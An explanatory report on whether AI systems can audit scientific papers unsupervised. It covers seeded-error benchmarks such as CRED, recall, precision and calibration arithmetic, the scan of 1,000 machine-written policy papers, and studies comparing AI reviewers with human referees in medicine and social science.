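# Can AI Systems Audit Research Without Human Supervision?

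## What an unsupervised audit must do and how it is measured

A research audit checks a scientific work for errors in its reasoning, mathematics, numbers, methods, citations, code or data. It is narrower than peer review, in which journals and conferences ask independent experts whether a paper deserves publication, because referees also judge whether the work is new and important. An audit checks only correctness, which *Auditing Optimization Papers with Agentic AI* (Udell, 2026) treats as one of several distinct properties that peer review judges.

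In the last few years, researchers have begun to use large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, to audit papers. The simplest auditor is a single model that is given a paper and asked to find what is wrong with it. More elaborate auditors run computer algebra on the equations or fetch the cited papers. Some reproduce a paper's results, as in *An LLM Workflow That Reproduces, Improves, and Extends Published Economics Research* (Schwartz, Andrews and Shapiro, 2026).

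The pressure to let such systems work alone comes from the volume of papers. Verma (2026), in *Can AI Help Fix Peer Review Instead of Breaking It?*, reports that the 2026 conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence drew nearly 29,000 submissions, about double the year before, and that unpaid people early in their careers do much of the refereeing. Human review already had well-known problems, including difficulty recruiting reviewers and failure to detect major errors, according to King and Worthington (2026) in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*. AI now writes papers too. Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott (2026), in *Verifying the Verifiers*, study machine-written evaluations of public policy and argue that checking them must also be automatic because nobody can check thousands by hand.

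### Degrees of supervision

An audit is unsupervised when someone acts on its result without a competent person checking it. Finding no problems counts as a result, because an editor may then accept the paper or another researcher may build on it.

Supervision comes in degrees. Under the closest supervision, an expert treats the AI's report as a list of leads and checks every finding against the paper before anyone acts on it. A wrong finding then takes up some of the expert's time but has no further effect. To find errors that the AI missed, the expert must also read the paper independently.

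It takes less expert time to have the AI sort the papers, so that an expert checks only the ones it flags and the rest pass. *The Economist* and the research-verification firm Refine came close to this in an exercise that Cowen (2026) quotes in *AIs vs. humans in economics papers*. Refine randomly drew 100 papers from those that the top five economics journals had accepted in the first nine months of 2026. Several AI models reviewed the papers thoroughly, and a human reviewer briefly checked them for serious errors. The exercise flagged 4,158 issues, and one paper in ten had at least one grave error.

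In a fully unsupervised audit, nobody checks anything. In October 2026, an apparently anonymous web page reported 2,035 problems in 138 papers by the economists Emmanuel Saez and Gabriel Zucman.

According to the audit's description of its method, reproduced in *Errors in the research of Emmanuel Saez and Gabriel Zucman* (Cowen, 2026), two AI models audited each paper separately, and a third agent tried to refute each claimed problem and graded those that survived. The description mentions no human checking, so 2,035 is the number of problems the models alleged.

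More supervision does not necessarily produce better results. A team led by Abel Brodeur compared how well human-only, AI-assisted and AI-led groups checked whether published findings could be reproduced. The AI-led groups did worst by a wide margin, with a reproduction rate of 37%, but the AI-assisted groups had no measurable advantage over the human-only groups and detected fewer major errors. The models used in the experiment are now old.

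### How a seeded-error test runs

To measure an auditor, testers need papers whose errors they already know. One source is natural errors, the real mistakes that authors made in their own papers. *When AI Co-Scientists Fail* (Son et al., 2025) gathered 83 published papers with 91 errors serious enough to prompt a correction or retraction. Natural errors are slow to collect, and public corrections create a risk of contamination, meaning that the model may have seen the test item or its answer in its training data, or may find it through a search during the test.

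The other supply is seeded errors, which a person or a model deliberately puts into a paper. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) gives the case for them. Testers control the type and severity of each error, can extend the test to new papers, and need not worry that the auditor will look up the answer, because no web page describes an error that someone invented last week. (The original paper may still be online, and a system that found it could compare the two versions.)

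Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, document the whole procedure for 30 recent preprints in astrophysics and machine learning. Their error taxonomy, the list of error types from which a benchmark's seeded errors come, covers citations, numerics, mathematics and general issues, each at three levels of severity, with 33 sub-types in all. A language model reads the paper's source file and proposes one small edit of a given sub-type. In a study of about 290,000 galaxies, the edit changed "290k" to "29k" in the body but not in the abstract, so the two differed by a factor of ten. In another paper, the edit turned an upper bound on the energy of cosmic-ray protons into a lower bound. A benchmark can also seed errors by deleting text. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, removed, among other things, a sentence explaining how a psychology study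 had calculated its main measure.

A program then checks each edit. Zubeldia and colleagues accept an edit only if the text to be replaced occurs exactly once, the replacement changes it, the citation keys stay the same and the document still compiles. These conditions ensure that the edit is applied cleanly, but not that it makes the paper wrong. *Tampered ML* (2026), a benchmark of altered experiment proposals, has further checks for that purpose, including whether the altered experiment is equivalent to the original and whether stray cues give the alteration away.

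Next, the auditor reads the papers. In the astrophysics and machine-learning test, each paper has four versions, one clean and three with four planted errors each. The shortest instruction any auditor received was a one-sentence request for a referee report, with no mention of planted errors.

Auditors write prose, so scoring requires deciding whether a remark about "inconsistent sample sizes", for example, refers to the missing zero. Usually a language model, called an LLM judge, decides by comparing the auditor's comment with the record of the known error. Zubeldia and colleagues use three judges from different companies and take the majority verdict. Nguyen, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems*, send a judge only the pairs of comments and known errors that pass a text-matching threshold. Moving the threshold anywhere between 0.6 and 0.9 changed their result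 by at most one detection out of 58.

### Recall, precision and false positives

This procedure measures recall, the share of the errors present that the auditor finds, which some papers call the detection rate. An auditor could achieve perfect recall by objecting to every sentence, so precision is needed as well. Precision is the share of the auditor's findings that are real errors. A finding that reports an error where there is none is a false positive.

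A reviewer can be harsh and still miss flaws. Hamroun (2026), in *Major Revision, Minor Accountability*, had four models review 200 articles from 20 journals, including *Nature*, *Science* and *Cell*. The models recommended major revision or rejection in 75.6% of their reviews. Yet when Hamroun planted one flaw in each manuscript, they found it only 17.0% to 60.5% of the time, depending on the model. A published article can still deserve major revision, so the 75.6% is not a false-positive rate.

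That ambiguity makes precision hard to measure. When an auditor objects to something the testers did not plant, it may have raised a false alarm, or it may have found a natural error that the authors and referees overlooked. Running the auditor on a clean copy isolates such objections, but someone still has to judge whether they are justified. In the test by Zubeldia and colleagues, the votes of any two judges correlated at 0.90 to 0.93 when they decided whether a comment matched a planted error, but at only 0.32 to 0.58 when they decided whether a general objection to a clean paper was justified. Litvak, who did not measure false positives, writes that precision, unlike recall, is not yet measurable.

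The term "false-positive rate" has two meanings. Zubeldia and colleagues use it for the share of *flags* that are wrong. In medical screening, it means the share of *healthy people* who test positive, which for audits would be the share of sound papers that the auditor flags. These two rates can differ greatly.

### A pile of 1,000 papers

In this invented example, 60 of 1,000 papers have a serious error. The auditor catches 90% of those 60 and wrongly flags 10% of the 940 sound papers.

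| | Flagged | Cleared | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers with a serious error | 54 | 6 | 60 |
| Sound papers | 94 | 846 | 940 |
| All papers | 148 | 852 | 1,000 |

Only 54 of the 148 flags are right, about 36%. The auditor wrongly flags a mere tenth of the sound papers, and yet nearly two thirds of its flags are wrong, simply because there are so many more sound papers to be wrong about. In general, if $p$ is the share of papers with a serious error, $r$ the recall and $f$ the share of sound papers flagged, then

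$$\text{precision} = \frac{p\,r}{p\,r + (1-p)\,f}.$$

Precision depends on the share of flawed papers in the pile as well as on the auditor. If 300 of 1,000 papers are flawed, the same auditor flags 270 of them along with 70 sound ones, so 79% of its flags are right. But its clean reports are less trustworthy, because 30 of the 660 papers it clears are flawed (4.5%), compared with 6 of 852 (0.7%) in the earlier pile. This matters for reading benchmarks, where flawed papers are usually far more common than among journal submissions. In the test by Zubeldia and colleagues, for example, three quarters of the copies contain planted errors.

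If experts check the flagged papers in the table, they read 148 papers instead of 1,000 and can clear the 94 that were wrongly flagged, but the 6 flawed papers that the auditor missed still get through. If nobody checks, the 94 remain wrongly flagged too. An editor who rejected all 148 because the auditor flagged them would be showing over-reliance, which means accepting an AI finding, or an AI report that nothing is wrong, with less checking than its reliability warrants.

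The table also depends on a clear definition of "flagged". Refine's exercise produced an average of about 42 issues per paper, and at that rate, flagging a paper for any issue at all would not distinguish flawed papers from sound ones. Someone has to decide how serious an issue must be to count. A lower threshold lets fewer flawed papers through but sends more sound ones to the experts.

### A mix of errors

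The first example took the auditor's recall as given. In practice the figure comes from a benchmark, and the benchmark contains only the errors on its list. Suppose, again with numbers invented for illustration, that 70% of natural errors are of listed types and the auditor finds 99% of them. (The best model that Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott tested reached 99% recall on seeded errors.) The remaining 30% are of types that nobody listed, and the auditor finds 20% of those. Its real recall is

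$$0.70 \times 0.99 + 0.30 \times 0.20 = 0.753,$$

or about 75%. Out of 1,000 natural errors it misses 247, where the benchmark score would suggest 10. Of the 247, 240 are of unlisted types. Further progress on the benchmark would barely help: a perfect score on the listed types would recover seven more errors.

Litvak says the most important limitation of his own test is that the planted errors may not resemble real ones and that the distribution of errors in real papers is unknown. The example optimistically assumes that the auditor finds natural errors of a listed type as easily as planted ones, which could well be false. A planted error is typically a local change to a paper that was written without it, so the surrounding text often contradicts it. An author who makes an honest mistake may repeat it consistently from the methods to the conclusion, leaving no contradiction for the auditor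 to notice.

*Evidence-Grounded Auditing of Identification Assumptions in Climate-Policy Causal Evaluations* (2026) states that its detection figures apply only to a fixed set of 33 variants of one test case, "not real papers at large".

### Three inferences

Stanford HAI's *Validating Claims About AI*, a guide for policymakers, recommends asking what someone claims about an AI system, what they actually tested, and what evidence connects the two. Tests of AI audits mostly measure recall on seeded errors. The claim is that people can act on the results of an open review, where nobody knows beforehand which errors a paper has, how many, or of what kind. Getting from the test to the claim takes three inferences.

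Inferring an audit's recall on natural errors from its recall on planted ones requires a taxonomy that covers the errors authors actually make, in roughly their real proportions. The planted errors must also be about as hard to find as natural ones, and the test must be free of contamination. Fodor (2025), in *Line Goes Up?*, makes the general point that a high score means little without reason to think the benchmark predicts performance on related real-world tasks.

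It is also a mistake to trust each finding because an audit has high recall. Anyone who rejects a paper because of a finding, or publishes a list of a colleague's mistakes, needs that finding to be right, including about how serious the error is. Recall doesn't measure this. Precision would help, if measured on papers with a realistic share of errors and with the same bar for seriousness. *In defense of astrophysics* (Durrett, 2026), for example, objects that many of the 872 "major errors" that one AI audit announced in published astrophysics papers were the AI's own mistakes.

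The last inference is that a paper with a clean report is sound. It depends on how many errors the auditor misses, including types of error that no benchmark lists. If recall in the pile of 1,000 papers were 75% instead of 90%, 15 of the 861 cleared papers would be flawed. The inference also depends on what the auditor was given, since a model that reads only the text may be unable to see a bug in the code. This inference is the hardest for a supervisor to check because a clean report contains no finding to compare with the paper. An expert who wants to confirm it has to repeat the whole audit, which is the work the AI was supposed to save.

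## Seeded errors in economics papers: the CRED benchmark

The strongest benchmark evidence for leaving audits to AI comes from economics. In July 2026, an OpenAI model, Codex 5.6 Sol, found 99% of the errors in a test that Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott, two economists at the University of Zurich, built for evaluations of public policy. They built the test because they had a large number of machine-written papers and did not know whether the papers were any good.

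### A thousand machine-written papers

The papers came from their Autonomous Policy Evaluation (APE) project, which generated 1,000 empirical papers between January and April 2026. A policy evaluation estimates the effect of a tax, subsidy, law or regulation on an outcome such as employment. According to Social Catalyst Lab's *Project APE*, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 proposed the questions, fetched real data from public sources, wrote and ran the statistical code, and drafted the papers. If it could not get the data for a question, it was supposed to switch to another question rather than invent data.

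Eleven other models from seven companies ranked ideas, reviewed drafts and checked code, so that no model evaluated its own work. Each paper went through six stages of review and revision. A Google model then judged the papers in a tournament against articles from leading economics journals.

AI had already reviewed these papers, but Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott still describe the papers' quality as unknown because hiring skilled people to review all 1,000 would have cost too much. An AI auditor, which they call a verifier, is cheap enough for the job, but using one leaves doubt about whether the auditor itself is reliable. They compare this to a problem that Rahman studied in economics in 2012, in which whoever hires a monitor needs some way to monitor the monitor.

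### What the codebook covers

Their guiding ideal is that "anything that can be verified, should be verified". As an example they imagine a paper that downloads panel data, meaning repeated observations of the same units, from the U.S. Census Bureau. The paper runs a two-way fixed effects regression and reports that a policy raised some outcome by 15 percentage points, with a p-value of 0.02. In its simplest form that regression is

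$$y_{it} = \alpha_i + \gamma_t + \beta D_{it} + \varepsilon_{it},$$

where $y_{it}$ is the outcome in place $i$ in year $t$, and $D_{it}$ is 1 if the policy is in force there and 0 if not. The term $\alpha_i$ absorbs permanent differences between places, $\gamma_t$ absorbs whatever happens everywhere in a given year, $\varepsilon_{it}$ is the remaining noise, and $\beta$ is the estimated effect of the policy.

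Each part of the imagined paper's claim is either true or false, such as that the data came from the Census Bureau or that the code ran the stated regression. Some parts can be checked with arithmetic alone. In a large sample, an effect of 15 points with a p-value of 0.02 implies a standard error of about 6.4 points. If the paper's table gives a standard error of 4, the p-value should be about 0.0002, so at least one of the three numbers is wrong.

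To turn the ideal into a test, Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott wrote the CRED (Classification of Research Errors and Defects) codebook, the first error taxonomy for policy evaluation that they know of. An auditor's score on the benchmark is the share of true errors under this taxonomy that it detects. Their main sample covers 80 configurations, each a particular model with particular settings and surrounding software. They also tried to move parts of the auditing into deterministic components, which give the same answer every time. Recomputing a p-value is an obvious candidate, since an ordinary program can do it.

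They accept that some things cannot be verified even in principle. A good candidate is the assumption behind the regression above. $\beta$ measures the policy's effect only if the places that adopted the policy would, without it, have followed the same path as the places that did not. Nobody can observe what would have happened. An auditor can check whether the two groups moved together before the policy and whether the paper defends the assumption sensibly, but it cannot verify the assumption itself. A paper can therefore pass every check that has a definite answer and still be wrong about the policy's effect.

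### From 30% to 99%

In early 2025, the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, missed around 70% of the errors. By February 2026 the best models missed about 17%, and in July the best model, Codex 5.6 Sol, missed 1%.

Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott compare this with the "march of nines", a phrase the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy uses about self-driving cars. Each additional nine of reliability, from 90% to 99% to 99.9%, takes about as much work as all the nines before it. In 1,000 papers with one error each, an auditor that catches 99% of errors misses ten, and one that catches 99.9% misses one.

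Prices fell even faster. The lowest price for 50% recall fell by a factor of about 90 over a year, and the lowest price for 20% recall fell by a factor of more than 400 in eight months. At a steady pace, the first halved about every eight weeks and the second about every four. But auditors at these recall levels are mediocre. One with 20% recall misses four out of five errors, so nobody should rely on it when it reports that a paper has none.

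Cheap auditors can be more useful in combination. Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott look for the Pareto frontier, the set of auditors that no rival beats on both cost and recall, and they found that ensembles built largely from open-weight models (models that anyone can download and run) are highly cost-effective. Some invented numbers show why this is plausible and why it needs care. Suppose ten auditors each find 20% of errors, independently of one another, and the ensemble reports whatever any member reports. Its recall is

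$$1 - 0.8^{10} \approx 0.89.$$

If each member also wrongly flags 10% of sound papers, again independently, the ensemble flags $1 - 0.9^{10}$, or 65%, of them. Requiring several members to agree would remove many of these false alarms but would also lower recall. A chart of recall against cost would make the ensemble look excellent without showing the false alarms.

### Several errors in one paper

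The 99% comes from papers with one error each. Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott also tested 18 configurations for interference, using papers with two errors, and found that recall was lower. The test does not yet include all of the newest models, so the drop in recall may be larger or smaller for the latest auditors than for older ones.

Interference has a few plausible causes. An auditor may write up one fatal flaw at length and say little about the other errors. One error can also hide another. For example, a wrong sample size in a table doesn't stand out if the text repeats it.

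Real papers usually contain several issues. Refine's exercise on accepted economics papers produced about 42 per paper, most of them minor. Without interference, an auditor that found each of 42 issues with 99% probability would find all of them in only about 66% of papers, since $0.99^{42} \approx 0.66$. Interference would lower that figure.

How much a missed error matters depends on the purpose of the audit. Suppose a paper has two serious errors and the auditor finds each with probability 0.9, independently. Finding one error is enough to stop publication, and the auditor finds at least one 99% of the time. Correcting the paper before publication requires finding both, which happens only 81% of the time.

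A sensible response is to correct whatever the auditor finds and run the auditor again, so that the second error is alone in the paper. This could recover much of the lost recall if the corrections are right. But an auditor that raises a new false positive on every pass will never return a clean report, so somebody has to decide that the remaining findings are wrong.

### Repeated runs and precision

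Language models can give different answers to the same request, so Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott also measured repeatability in 10 configurations. Agreement between runs affects what a recall figure means. An auditor with 80% recall might find the same 80% of errors every time, so running it again would find no more. If it instead has an independent 80% chance of finding each error on each run, three runs together would find $1 - 0.2^3$, or 99.2%, of the errors on average.

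The two auditors have identical benchmark scores, but repeated runs help only the second. A single clean report from the second auditor is also harder to rely on, because another run might well have found an error. High agreement between runs indicates only that a result is unlikely to be due to luck, because an auditor can miss the same error ten times in a row.

To measure precision, Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott had an expert, Bente Presse, judge the auditor's findings. An expert can credit the auditor with real faults that nobody planted. But Presse judged the findings of an older model, Codex 5.5 at its "high" setting, which had the best recall when they chose it.

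The 99% recall therefore comes from the newer model, while the measured precision comes from the older one. The two figures can't be combined to describe a single auditor, because a model can raise its recall simply by flagging more errors, which can lower its precision.

### Calibration

If an auditor's findings are sometimes wrong, it would help to know which ones to doubt. An auditor can attach a confidence score to each finding, and people could then check the doubtful findings and accept the rest. This works if the scores are calibrated, meaning that findings with a stated confidence of 95% turn out to be right 95% of the time, and likewise at every other level. In symbols, for every score $c$,

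$$P(\text{finding is right} \mid \text{stated confidence } c) = c.$$

Here is an invented auditor that falls short of this.

| Stated confidence | Findings | Wrong if calibrated | Actually wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 200 | 10 | 40 |
| 80% | 100 | 20 | 35 |
| 60% | 50 | 20 | 25 |

An editor who can tolerate 5% of findings being wrong might accept the top row without review. The editor would expect 10 wrong findings but get 40, a fifth of the row. No row in the table meets the 5% standard, so the confidence scores save no work, and a person has to check all 350 findings.

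These scores still carry some information, since the findings in the top row are right more often than those in the bottom row. The editor could learn that findings this auditor scores at 95% are right 80% of the time and adjust, but only after experts had judged enough findings, and the adjustment may fail on a new kind of paper. If the auditor gave every finding the same 95%, no adjustment would separate the correct ones from the incorrect ones.

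Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott conclude that the confidence scores they tested are too poorly calibrated to be used for deciding when human review is unnecessary. Of the limits they report, this one bears most directly on unsupervised audits, because an AI auditor that misses some errors and raises some false alarms could still handle the easy cases alone if it reliably recognized the hard ones and passed them to a person.

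### The scan of the 1,000 papers

Once they had the benchmark, Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott ran an AI auditor over the APE papers. According to the *Economist* article that Cowen quotes, the auditor found errors in every paper and at least one severe error in 842 of them, including some that invalidated a paper's main result. The article mentions no human check of these findings, so the number is an example of what an unsupervised audit produces.

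What the 842 means depends on a quantity that recall does not supply, the share $f$ of papers without a severe error that the auditor flags anyway. If $q$ is the share of all papers flagged and $r$ the recall, here the chance of flagging a paper that does have a severe error, then the true share of severely flawed papers is

$$p = \frac{q - f}{r - f}.$$

Set $q$ at 0.842 and, generously, $r$ at 0.99. The table shows the result for three invented values of $f$.

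| Share of other papers wrongly flagged | Papers with a severe error | Papers wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 834 | 17 |
| 50% | 698 | 151 |
| 80% | 221 | 623 |

The count of 842 is consistent with severe flaws in five papers in six, but also with severe flaws in fewer than a quarter. Even a competent auditor could wrongly flag 80% of the papers that have no severe flaw, because if it makes many separate judgements about a paper, one mistake is enough to flag it. Having experts judge the severe findings in even a modest random sample of these papers would narrow the range a great deal.

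The scan is a problem for unsupervised review whether or not most of its flags are right. Other AI models had already reviewed these papers in several stages. If most of the 842 flags are right, those reviewers missed severe errors in most of the papers, and if most are wrong, the later auditor wrongly flagged hundreds of papers. The trend in model ability supports the first possibility, since the models of early 2026 were weaker auditors than those of that summer. If so, a pipeline of a dozen models checking each other's work produced mostly unreliable papers while appearing to have thorough quality control.

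### Human-written papers and unlisted errors

Refine's exercise found a grave error in one in ten accepted papers from top economics journals, compared with 842 in 1,000 for APE. *The Economist* cautions that the two exercises are not directly comparable. A person took part in Refine's checking, and its papers had already passed human referees, while the APE papers had not been refereed. Refine's figures also vary with how serious an error must be to count. Marginal Revolution's *Is AI currently helping economic research?* (2026) reports a higher number that Ben Golub, one of Refine's creators, gave earlier in the year. He said the tool was finding problems in at least a third of papers that referees at top journals had already seen. Golub has a product to promote, and a "problem" can be much less serious than a grave error.

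If severe errors are rarer in journal articles, an auditor's precision will be lower there. For the auditor in the first row of the table, 98% of flags on the APE papers are right, but barely half would be right on journal articles if one in ten has a severe error. An editor who relied on the precision measured on machine-written papers would trust the auditor's flags on human-written ones far too much.

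Recall may not carry over to human papers either. APE papers come from one pipeline, with one model doing most of the writing and data from public sources, whereas human authors may use confidential records and describe an important choice only in an appendix. One way to reduce this difference is to insert errors into human papers. *FLAWS* (2025) does this with 713 pairs of papers and errors. Language models edited peer-reviewed papers to introduce errors that invalidate a key claim, and an auditor had to identify and locate each error. The surrounding papers are realistic, but the errors are still generated by a model and may differ from those researchers make.

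Results are much less encouraging for errors that economists made themselves. In an abstract posted in Marginal Revolution's *How well does current AI find errors in economics papers?* (2026), Alexis Akira Toda of Emory University describes asking several AI systems to check four published papers in economic theory, each with an error he had helped identify or correct. ChatGPT Pro did best and occasionally produced counterexamples and corrected proofs, but no model found a true error without substantial human guidance. Toda warns that contamination complicates the results, though a model that had already seen the corrections should have found the errors more easily.

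Four papers are a small sample, and finding a false step in a proof is a different task from auditing a regression. The experiments also predate Codex 5.6 Sol, so repeating them might give better results. Still, Toda found AI useful for checking a suspected flaw once a person had pointed to it, and unreliable at deciding where to look. A single recall score doesn't distinguish between these abilities. Toda thinks a competent person working with a frontier model can already outperform current peer review, which is an argument for supervised AI audits.

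A codebook partly settles where an auditor built around it should look, but errors outside the codebook remain difficult. Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott do not claim that CRED covers every verifiable error, and they limit their results to detection under a given classification. They expect the codebook, now at version 0.92, to evolve through revisions, as the International Classification of Diseases has. A future version could lower the 99% without any model getting worse, by adding types of error that are hard for models to detect, such as errors of omission.

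The regression in their example shows how an important error can be missing from everyone's list. Economists used two-way fixed effects for decades to study policies that different places adopted at different times. Around 2020, econometricians including Andrew Goodman-Bacon showed that if a policy's effect changes over time, these estimates can be badly biased and even have the wrong sign. A codebook from 2010 would very likely have omitted this error, so an auditor could have scored 100% under it while approving every affected paper.

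An AI author and an AI auditor could share such a blind spot today, since both learn from the same literature. *Theorist Toolbox* (2026), which describes a method for using AI agents in economic theory, notes that an error in a proof will go undetected if the model that proposes the result and the model that checks it both accept the same false lemma. Using models from different companies, as APE does, gives some protection against mistakes peculiar to one model, but much less against a mistake in the textbooks.

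One could estimate how much CRED leaves out by collecting published corrections and critical comments on human-written policy evaluations and counting how many of the errors fit one of CRED's error types. The count would omit errors that nobody has noticed yet, but it would give a first estimate of the share of natural errors to which the 99% could apply. Running the auditor on the original papers would show how many of the known errors it finds.

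## AI reviews compared with human reviews in medicine and social science

The 99% on CRED measures an auditor against a complete list of errors. Many supporters of AI review think AI reviewers should instead be compared with human reviewers, because a journal that turns down an AI reviewer gets a human one. Paul Bloom, a psychologist who edits *Behavioral and Brain Sciences*, has argued this in the *Chronicle of Higher Education*. *AI Reviews Might Beat Human Peer Reviews* (Turner, 2026) retells his argument as a call for comparison with the median reviewer, who is tired, overburdened and unpaid.

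The strength of this argument depends on how many errors human reviewers catch. Medical journals have measured this since the 1990s by sending reviewers manuscripts with planted errors, the same method today's AI benchmarks use.

### What human reviewers find

Godlee, Gale and Martyn (1998) inserted eight weaknesses into a paper that the *British Medical Journal* (BMJ) had accepted and sent it to 420 of the journal's reviewers. They tested whether reviewers do better when they cannot see the authors' names or when they must sign their reports. Neither made a measurable difference. The 221 reviewers who replied mentioned, on average, two of the eight weaknesses.

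Schroter and colleagues (2008) ran a larger experiment with 607 BMJ reviewers. *A guide to performing a peer review of randomised controlled trials* reports that they altered three published trials and removed anything that identified the authors. Each paper contained five minor errors and nine major ones, including biased randomization. In a randomized trial, chance decides which patients get the treatment, so that the treated and untreated groups are otherwise alike. If doctors can steer healthier patients towards the new drug, it will look better than it is.

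*Keep calm and carry on* reports that between 418 and 522 reviewers read each paper and found an average of 2.58 to 3.0 of the nine major errors. Schroter and colleagues also trained some of the reviewers, with little effect. *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review* pooled four randomized trials and likewise found no effect of training on the quality of reports, although the trials differed a lot and the estimate was imprecise.

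Reviewers also overlook large problems. *Perceptions of Conflict of Interest Disclosures among Peer Reviewers* describes another experiment with a fictitious manuscript, in which 68% of reviewers did not realize that the results failed to support the conclusions. *Four Proposals to Help Improve the Medical Research Literature* cites a study of real randomized trials in which reviewers identified only a fifth of the reporting deficiencies, meaning places where a paper leaves out something readers need.

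These figures are somewhat unfair to the reviewers. Journals do not ask them for a full list of errors, and a reviewer who has found one fatal flaw may recommend rejection and stop there. A reviewer with an independent 29% chance of finding each major error (2.6 out of nine) will find at least one of nine 95% of the time. But few real papers have nine major errors, and if a paper has only one, the same reviewer will miss it 71% of the time.

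### Fifteen models on the 2008 test

In October 2026, Ruslan Rust of the University of Southern California and colleagues in the United States, Canada and Singapore gave Schroter's test to 15 language models and posted their paper on medRxiv, a medical preprint server. According to Geekweek's *Koniec błędów w pracach medycznych?*, the models found between 53% and 96% of the errors, while the human reviewers found 27%. Claude Opus 5.5 scored highest.

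Rust and colleagues also built a newer set of papers from randomized trials published in 2026, with the same 14 types of error. They wanted to reduce the risk that models had memorized the papers, according to Гоменюк (2026) in *Большие языковые модели лучше людей обнаружили методологические ошибки в клинических исследованиях*, a report in the Russian science magazine *N + 1*. Opus 5.5 found 99% of the errors in the newer set. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol scored 94% and its GPT-6 Luna 86%. The models took between 1.4 and 16.3 minutes on average, whereas reviewers in an earlier BMJ trial needed nearly two hours.

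All of the errors were planted. The human scores come from the 607 reviewers in the 2008 experiment, and there is no human score for the 2026 trials. Humans and AI can therefore be compared directly only on the old papers, where Opus 5.5 scored 96% and the reviewers scored 27%. Opus 5.5 may have seen those papers in training, because the original trials and a description of the planted errors have been public for years. But it did slightly better on the new papers, which it would not have done if memory explained its score.

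The scores, including the 96%, measure only recall, the share of planted errors that a review caught. Two other Claude models, Fable 5 and Opus 5, judged each review against a fixed answer key of those errors, and Гоменюк gives no separate count of wrong objections.

The test's choice of errors also favors models. Biased randomization and missing ethical approval appear on the standard checklists for reporting clinical trials, which any large model has read many times. A model can do well on this test by working steadily through such a checklist. That is a real advantage over a tired referee who skips half of it, and it may well explain most of the 69-point gap. The test is weaker evidence of how well models catch errors that appear on no checklist, such as a measurement that a specialist would know to distrust.

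### Paid experts against Claude

King and Worthington compared whole reviews of real drafts, without planting errors, and looked for the best human reviews they could find. Both work at Harvard's Institute for Quantitative Social Science, which runs rapidPeer, a service that gives researchers feedback on a draft before they submit it to a journal. Specialists in the field choose each reviewer from another university, and rapidPeer pays the reviewer well and offers the prospect of more paid work. Reviewers must read the whole paper and write at least one and a half to two pages of constructive comments. They do not know who wrote the paper.

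The comparison covers every eligible submission from 2019 to 2026, a total of 124 drafts and 134 human reviews. Of the 74 authors who answered a survey, 88% rated their review's quality as high or very high, and former editors of major journals told King and Worthington that the reviews were among the best they had seen. If AI did better than these reviewers, it should easily do better than Bloom's median reviewer.

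Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed each draft under two conditions. In the "matched" condition, it received the instructions that rapidPeer gives its human reviewers and had no tools. In the "tuned" condition, it had a prompt written for the task and could search the web, which it did about 12 times per review. King and Worthington wrote this prompt before any judging and left out the judging criteria.

The main judge was GPT-5.5, which comes from a different company than Claude. It compared each pair of reviews twice, once in each order, and a review won only if GPT-5.5 chose it both times. Three former journal editors also each compared ten randomly chosen pairs. Turner notes that they did not know AI had written one review in every pair. The table shows the main results. The fullest account of them is 新智元's *人类审稿被AI一波团灭！哈佛派出最强专家，错误率高达3倍* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology outlet.

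| Measure | Judge | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Better review overall | GPT-5.5 | AI in all 132 decided pairs; 2 undecided |
| Better review overall | Three former editors | AI in 26 of 30 judgments |
| Better review in each of seven areas | GPT-5.5 | AI in 92% to 100% of pairs |
| Quality from 0 to 10 | GPT-5.5 | AI 8.7, human 6.0 |
| Claims that the manuscript contradicts | A model with the manuscript | AI 5.5%, human 15.9% |

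The result held up under many checks. Claude won all 44 pairs in which the two reviews were of similar length. To test whether GPT-5.5 merely favored AI prose style, King and Worthington had Claude rewrite the human reviews in its own style without changing their arguments, and the human reviews still won no pairs. They also checked for contamination, since Claude might have seen the published versions of older drafts. Without web access, Claude scored 8.2 on drafts from 2022 and earlier and 8.1 on those from 2025 and 2026, so earlier exposure seems to have helped little, if at all.

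### What each measure captures

Most of these measures capture how useful a review looks to someone who has not read the paper. GPT-5.5 based its overall ranking on the two reviews alone, and the editors had not read the manuscripts either, as EconoTimes' *Harvard Study Finds AI Reviews Beat Experts in 132 Decided Comparisons* (2026) points out. Such a judge can tell whether a review is specific, clear and constructive, but not whether an objection is true, unless it is obviously absurd. King and Worthington later gave GPT-5.5 the full manuscript as well, and it still ranked the AI review higher in at least 132 of the 134 pairs, according to Dolan's *AI-written peer reviews outscored top human experts in blind comparisons* (2026).

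The seven areas are theory, methods, weaknesses, framing, communication, figures and tables, and sources. Scores in some of them mainly reflect how much a review covers. Human reviewers averaged only 2.95 out of 10 on figures and tables, 新智元 reports, because many never mentioned the figures. On sources, the tuned Claude scored 9.55 against 4.73 for the humans and won every paired comparison, but without web search it won only 62%. Finding overlooked literature helps an author, but omitting a relevant citation doesn't make a paper wrong.

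The last row of the table is the most relevant to auditing. King and Worthington split the matched AI reviews and the human reviews into separate claims, and a model compared each claim with the manuscript. It marked a claim wrong only if the manuscript contained evidence against it. For example, a reviewer's complaint that the paper had no robustness tests would be wrong if section 5 reported some. The model found the claim wrong in 152 of 956 assessments of human claims, compared with 57 of 1,039 assessments of Claude's claims.

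The checking model seems to have been reliable. 新智元 reports that people rechecked 90 of its verdicts and agreed with 87, and that in the other three it had wrongly faulted Claude. King and Worthington also tested it on 258 true claims and 258 claims that they had reversed by changing a few words. It caught all the reversed claims and rejected none of the true ones.

This is good evidence that Claude misdescribes papers less often than paid experts do. But the share of its objections that are mistaken may be higher than 5.5%, because a mistaken objection goes into the total but counts as an error only if the manuscript contradicts it. The manuscript will rarely do so for many of the objections that could discredit a paper, such as that an instrument is invalid or that a sample is too unusual to generalize from.

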